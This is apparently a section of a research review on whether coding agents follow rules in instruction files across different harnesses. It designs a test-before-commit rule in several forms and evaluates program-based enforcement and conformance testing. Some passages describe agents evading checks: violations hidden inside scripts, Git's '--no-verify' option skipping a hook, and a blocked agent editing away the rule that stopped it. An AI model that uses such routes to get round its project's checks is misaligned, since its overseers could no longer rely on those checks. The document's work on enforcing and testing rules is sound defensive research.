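Studies that measured compliance in coding harnesses did not isolate the harness's effect. Voria and colleagues found that commits by GitHub's Copilot complied with 66.0% of applicable instructions on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. But the agents worked in different projects under different rules, often with different models. Copilot's lead over Codex also disappeared when the researchers kept only instructions with more evidence behind them. Tsuchida and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, and Huang and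 colleagues varied the placement of rules, not the harness.

Work on safety comes closer, but its results conflict. Huyut cites one study in which coding agents committed harmful violations at nearly identical rates under three frameworks, and another in which the same model's safety differed between its vendor's harness and a shared one. Resisting a harmful action also differs from remembering to run the tests, because a model may refuse to do harm without any project rule.

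No published experiment seems to have measured whether the same model follows the same ordinary project rule on the same coding tasks in two widely used harnesses. Such an experiment looks feasible, since Liu and Han already ran Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses. A researcher could repeat their set-up with McMillan's `@tracked` rule and count the functions that carry the comment.

The researcher would have to decide what "the same rule" means, though. Leaving the rule in AGENTS.md and letting each harness deliver it would measure the difference a team would experience. Inserting identical text under the same role would remove the effects of loading and framing, leaving those of the built-in prompt, the tools and how the harness manages long sessions. Comparing the two versions would show whether delivery caused the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the all-rules rate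 from 80% to 70%, the researcher would need about 290 independent sessions in each harness.

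## Writing one specification for several harnesses

Many teams already share one set of rules between harnesses. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* counted 2,388 popular repositories with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,722 of them, one file points to the other, and only 598 keep two files with separate content. A single text is easy to maintain, but teams that share one are assuming that what works best in one harness also works best in another.

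### Keep the meaning and the test, vary the rest

The experiment on wording contradicts that assumption. Tsuchida and colleagues found no single sentence that worked best for every pair of model and harness they tested, because adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5. Notation is no easier to standardise, since Eliav found that neither Markdown nor plain text was reliably better. The specification's author can't fully control placement either, because each harness sets the role and the surrounding text.

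A team can still use the same requirement and the same test of whether an agent met it. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark this way. They made each rule narrow enough to judge from the record of a run, then phrased it to suit where it appeared without changing its meaning. A team can compare compliance rates between harnesses that word a rule differently, but only if the test is the same.

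That recommendation is an inference, because nobody has compared teams that adapt their rules to each harness with teams that use one text for all of them. Each recommendation below has one of three labels. "Tested" means an experiment changed the feature and measured compliance. "Inferred" means the recommendation follows from related experiments or from how harnesses work. "Untested" means it is based only on judgement.

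### The parts of a portable rule

| Part | In the test rule | Failure it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every commit, on every branch | The agent applies the rule too narrowly, or a program applies it too widely | Inferred |
| Required action | Run `npm test` after the last edit; commit only if it passes | The agent runs one convenient test, or treats the rule as a suggestion | Tested for the strength of the verb; inferred for naming the command |
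| Exceptions | Commits that change only files in `docs/` | The agent invents exemptions, or a program blocks legitimate work | Untested |
| Precedence | Above other project documents, below an explicit user request to skip the tests | The agent follows the wrong source in a conflict | Tested |
| Reason | Untested commits make later failures hard to trace | People and agents misjudge cases that the author didn't foresee | Tested, with opposite effects in different models |
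| Observable check | `npm test` passed between the last edit and the commit | Nobody can tell whether the agent complied | Inferred |

A rule often gets its scope from the text around it and loses that scope when someone moves it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". Without the headings, the line appears to cover frontend code as well. The paper's system, which turns instruction files into program checks, therefore has a model rewrite each line as a sentence that includes its headings. An author can do the same by hand.

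A firm verb is the safe choice for a file that several models will read. In the supplier experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Grok mostly stopped complying when the verb was softer, while GPT-OSS complied every time with all seven verbs tested.

In the census of instruction files, 53.7% of repositories with such files include at least one exception, but 74.0% of individual instructions come without a reason. Given the mixed results on whether reasons improve compliance, omitting them from the text the model reads does little harm. A missing reason matters more to whoever has to decide two years later whether the rule is still needed.

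Some organisations already keep policies in a shared structured format. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a YAML format from IBM with a version number, a description of each risk, a type of reply, and lists of what a reply can't contain and what it may contain. The format governs what a model says, so it has no field for the order of an agent's actions. Its "exception" field names an error that the software should raise after a violation, not a case that the rule exempts.

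IBM's small user study suggests that templates should be simple. Six legal and technical staff reduced 102 draft policies to 80, partly by removing duplicates, and three other legal experts wrote a new policy. Both groups understood the format but mostly ignored fields such as the version and the error name, and the second group copied the YAML into Word to edit it. A team could ask the rule's author for the six parts above and leave version numbers and identifiers to a developer. Baracaldo and colleagues also built a tool that looks for content one policy allows and another forbids, which is easier when every policy has the same fields.

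### One rule in four versions

The full source entry for the test rule might look like this:

```yaml
id: tests-before-commit
version: 3
scope: every commit, on every branch
action: run `npm test` after the last edit; commit only if it passes
exceptions: commits that change only files in docs/
precedence:
  above: other project documents
  below: an explicit user request to skip the tests
reason: untested commits make later failures hard to trace
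check: npm test passed between the last edit and the commit
```

This entry is for the people who maintain the rule and for any script that generates the other versions. No harness loads it. Pasting it into AGENTS.md would give the model fields it doesn't need, and a model following OpenAI's Model Spec might treat the YAML as quoted text without authority.

The version for AGENTS.md is ordinary prose:

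```markdown
- Before every commit, on every branch, run `npm test` after your last
  edit and commit only if it passes. The only exceptions are commits that
  change nothing outside `docs/` and explicit user requests to skip the
  tests. This rule overrides other project documents.
```

CLAUDE.md then needs only the line `@AGENTS.md`, as *Claude Code Memory* recommends. The import also works in the versions and setups that, according to claude.nagdy.me, don't support AGENTS.md. The prose begins with a direct command and uses "every" because of the results on wording. It leaves out the reason, but a team could add it for a model shown to benefit.

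The steps for dealing with a failed test could go into a skill:

```markdown
---
name: commit
description: Use before every commit. The tests must pass first.
---
1. Run `npm test`, unless every changed file is in `docs/`.
2. If a test fails, fix the cause and run the whole suite again.
3. Commit only if the suite has passed since your last edit.
```

The line in AGENTS.md should stay even after a team adds the skill, because the model may never open the skill and skill descriptions did badly in the pilot on conflicting rules.

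The last version is a program:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Exit code 0 lets the commit continue; exit code 2 blocks it.
changed=$(git status --porcelain --no-renames | cut -c4-)
if echo "$changed" | grep -qv '^docs/'; then
  npm test >&2 || {
    echo "Blocked: fix the failing tests, run 'npm test', then commit." >&2
    exit 2
  }
fi
exit 0
```

Git can run this script as a pre-commit hook. This is the most portable of the four versions because Git calls the hook whichever harness the agent uses, even if the commit happens inside another script. The main gap is the `--no-verify` option, which makes Git skip the hook.

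Claude Code can also call the script as one of its own hooks, with a short wrapper that picks out commands containing `git commit`. The hook can block a commit, but according to Anthropic, if it returns no decision, the command still goes through the normal permission process.

| Version | What it loses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Source entry | Any effect on the agent | A version history and one definition of compliance |
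| AGENTS.md, imported by CLAUDE.md | The reason, the check and the version number | Presence in the input from the start of a session |
| Skill | Certainty that the model reads the steps; the precedence; the user's right to skip the tests | Instructions for handling a failure |
| Program check | The user's right to skip the tests | A block that doesn't depend on the model's decision |

The program is stricter than the rule. It has no access to the conversation, so it blocks an untested commit even when the user has asked for one, and the user has to make that commit personally. It also runs the tests if any unfinished code is present, even when the commit contains only documentation.

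### Which written rules a program can check

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, surveyed 84 instruction files from 64 popular repositories, mostly AI-agent projects, and divided them into 2,116 statements. About 64% were rules, and the rest described the project. The 1,361 rules differ in what a program would have to observe to check them:

| What a program must observe | Share of rules | Example |
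|---|---|---|
| Nothing suitable: the rule concerns reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer `const` to `let` |
| A single action | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| The order of several actions, or the movement of data | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The figures suggest that a program could check most rules, but only 26.4% of those checkable rules are ready to compile, meaning they name every command, path or pattern the program would need. Among rules about order or data movement, 95% depend on something outside the text, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The source entry names that command, `npm test`.

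Voria and colleagues were less optimistic because they looked only at finished commits. In their manually checked sample, 1,145 instructions were explicit and described a concrete action, but they could check compliance with only 585 of them from the files. They couldn't check "Run the linter", for example, because a linter that finds no problems leaves no trace in the files. The test rule has the same problem, since a commit looks identical whether or not the agent tested it, so a checker has to monitor the agent's commands or run the tests itself.

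### What enforcement adds

*ContextCov* has the most direct comparison of written rules with program checks. A model sorts each rule by whether it concerns commands, code patterns, project structure or a design principle. Another model then writes a Python check or, if the rule concerns a design principle, criteria for a model to apply. Wrapper programs intercept forbidden commands, and other checks examine the code.

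Sharma ran GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories, using AGENTS.md files that a model had compiled from each project's documentation and settings. The share of final patches with no violations rose from 67.0% with the file alone to 88.3% when the agent also got up to five rounds of feedback from the checks. With feedback, the agent also fixed more bugs (57.3% against 53.0%), though the average task took 29% longer.

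The 88.3% is useful evidence that an agent will fix what a program reports. It isn't an independent measure of obedience to the file, because the checks that scored the patches had also told the agent what to correct. When a separate model reviewed the final patches against AGENTS.md, it found no violations in 30.1% of those made with the checks and 29.2% of those made without them. Sharma concludes that the violations it found were ones the checks didn't cover. That may be right, but then the improvement didn't extend beyond what the checks covered.

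Sharma also reports 50.3% compliance when a model critic gave the feedback instead, which would make criticism worse than no feedback. That figure is suspect because the paper gives identical results for those patches under the program checks and the model reviewer (151 of 300 clean, with 1.01 violations on average). Two such different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of results may have been copied in place of the other.

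*ActPlane* enforces rules in the operating system, where it can detect commands that an agent runs indirectly. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules and wrote five situations for each, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. Some violations were direct, while others were hidden in a script or an innocent-looking file. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 cases. Three systems that checked only the agent's tool calls did so in 45.3% to 48.9% of cases, and they caught almost none of the hidden violations. A Claude Code hook that searches for `git commit` can also miss a commit made inside a script, which is another reason to install the check in Git.

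After ActPlane detected a violation and explained it, the agent went on to comply 97.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a generic refusal, although the system detected nearly as many violations in that case. The explanations covered how to comply as well as what the agent had done wrong, so this result supports giving the next step more than giving a justification. The error message in the script therefore names `npm test`.

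In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a whole policy document containing 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. An earlier team had programmed 23 of them by hand. A model drafted the rules in Cedar, a language for deciding whether to permit a request. A program checked each draft for errors and contradictions, a second model compared its meaning with the original, and the first model revised it. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded sessions to see which ones the new rules would have stopped.

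The new rules blocked 55.7% of ordinary sessions in which the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-written rules. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of wider coverage. But the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of all ordinary sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the set-up. A single rule forbidding every change would have scored about as well. They didn't measure whether the blocks were correct or whether an agent could still do its job. Some of the Cedar rules came from the earlier team's code rather than the policy document.

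Cedar couldn't enforce the test rule by itself because it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. The harness would have to track whether the tests had passed since the last edit and include that fact in the request. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

### Errors in translation

A program can't apply a rule that calls for judgement, and translating even a simple rule into code can change its meaning. Voria and colleagues had a model write scripts for 6,552 instructions that seemed checkable, and their tests accepted a script for 62.9% of them. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% implemented the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to turn an example into a requirement, so that a script would accept only the file name the instruction's author had used as an illustration.

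Reviewers in Sharma's study confirmed 82.8% of the 384 violations that the generated checks had reported in existing code, so roughly one report in six was a false alarm. The review did not cover violations that the checks missed. In *ActPlane*, all 607 rules that the operating system could enforce compiled within two attempts, but compiling did not guarantee a correct translation. In the later trial, the system wrongly stopped 18 of 76 compliant cases, 17 of them because the rule had been translated too broadly.

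The test rule shows how easily this happens. Zheng and colleagues include a version for a Go project, which blocks a commit unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go file. Testing a single package would seem to satisfy it, although the instruction in its error message is to run the whole suite. The script above could also have gone wrong if it had applied the documentation exception in a natural way, by checking only files already staged for the commit. Agents often stage and commit in one command, and a Claude Code hook runs before that command starts. The script would then find nothing staged, treat the commit as having no code changes, and let it through.

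Sharma responds by interpreting ambiguous rules strictly. "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the author meant only one directory. A false alarm prompts somebody to write down the missing exception, whereas a missed violation can go unnoticed for months. This argument is persuasive when a developer is present to correct the rule, but less so when an agent works unattended overnight. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers respond to overly strict policies by turning protection off altogether.

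Sharma also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to the instruction file. A person should approve each change, or the agent could remove the rule that stopped it. ActPlane addresses this risk by letting agents add restrictions but never loosen the ones they inherit.

For rules that need judgement, Sharma has a model assess the code and issue a warning instead of blocking it, while Zheng and colleagues leave such rules out. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) has a sensible general policy that a model may draft the formal rule, but the draft must pass a set of checks, including test cases with known answers, before a person adopts it. If no complete check exists, the draft can only be used to start a review. None of these replies refutes the objection, and rules that need judgement remain text.

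Test cases for a rule about commits are easy to write. The script should block a commit after a failing test, allow one after a passing test, allow a change to documentation alone, and handle staging and committing in a single command. A team should keep these cases and rerun all of them whenever the script changes. Zheng and colleagues had their translator revise the rules behind 28 missed violations once, which fixed 26. But they reran only those 28 cases, so we don't know whether the revised rules also blocked more legitimate work.

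### A conformance test for each harness

A program check makes compliance with some rules nearly certain, but a team still needs to know whether each harness delivers the written rules to the model and whether the model follows them. The steps of the testing procedure come from the experiments that most clearly separated the causes of failure. The procedure as a whole is untested, because nobody has shown that routine testing improves compliance.

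1. **Confirm that the rule is in the input.** Capture a request or use the harness's own list of loaded files. Claude Code also has an event called `InstructionsLoaded`, according to claude-cli-mastery.pages.dev, which a hook could use to keep a log. One run is usually enough, since the harness follows the same loading procedure each time. Rules for subfolders need a run that opens a file there.

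2. **Run the same tasks with and without the rule.** The difference shows the rule's effect, since an agent may test its work anyway. The tasks should ask for a commit, because some built-in prompts forbid unrequested ones. The blocking script should only record violations during these runs. Otherwise, the results will measure the script.

3. **Include conflicts.** For the test rule, one task could have the user ask to skip the tests, in which case the agent should skip them. Another could include an old contributor guide that says local testing is unnecessary, which the agent should disregard. A team that wants to know which source wins in general, rather than whether this rule works, also has to swap the two instructions.

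4. **Repeat after updates.** The loading check is cheap enough to run on every new version of the harness. The full comparison is worth repeating when the model changes or when a captured request shows new instructions around the rule.

The comparisons need more runs than most people expect. Suppose that compliance is p₁ in one harness and p₂ in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a team needs about this many independent runs in each:

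n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 80% and 70% compliance, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 runs per harness. The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

| Compliance in the two harnesses | Runs needed in each |
|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
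| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 60% | 78 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |

Repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent, because an agent that skips the tests once is likely to skip them again. Tsuchida and colleagues therefore averaged the three runs of each task and treated the average as one result. If a team runs every task three times and the correlation between those runs is 0.5, it needs 580 runs per harness from about 193 tasks, twice as many runs as if they were all independent. Using the same tasks in both harnesses and comparing the results task by task reduces that number somewhat.

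Few teams will pay for hundreds of runs per rule. Twenty runs in each harness would reliably detect only a large drop in compliance, such as from 80% to about 40%, but that is enough to catch a rule that has stopped loading or that a new built-in instruction now contradicts. A rule that is never broken in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 17%, so a small test can't show that a written rule is safe to rely on when a single violation would be serious.
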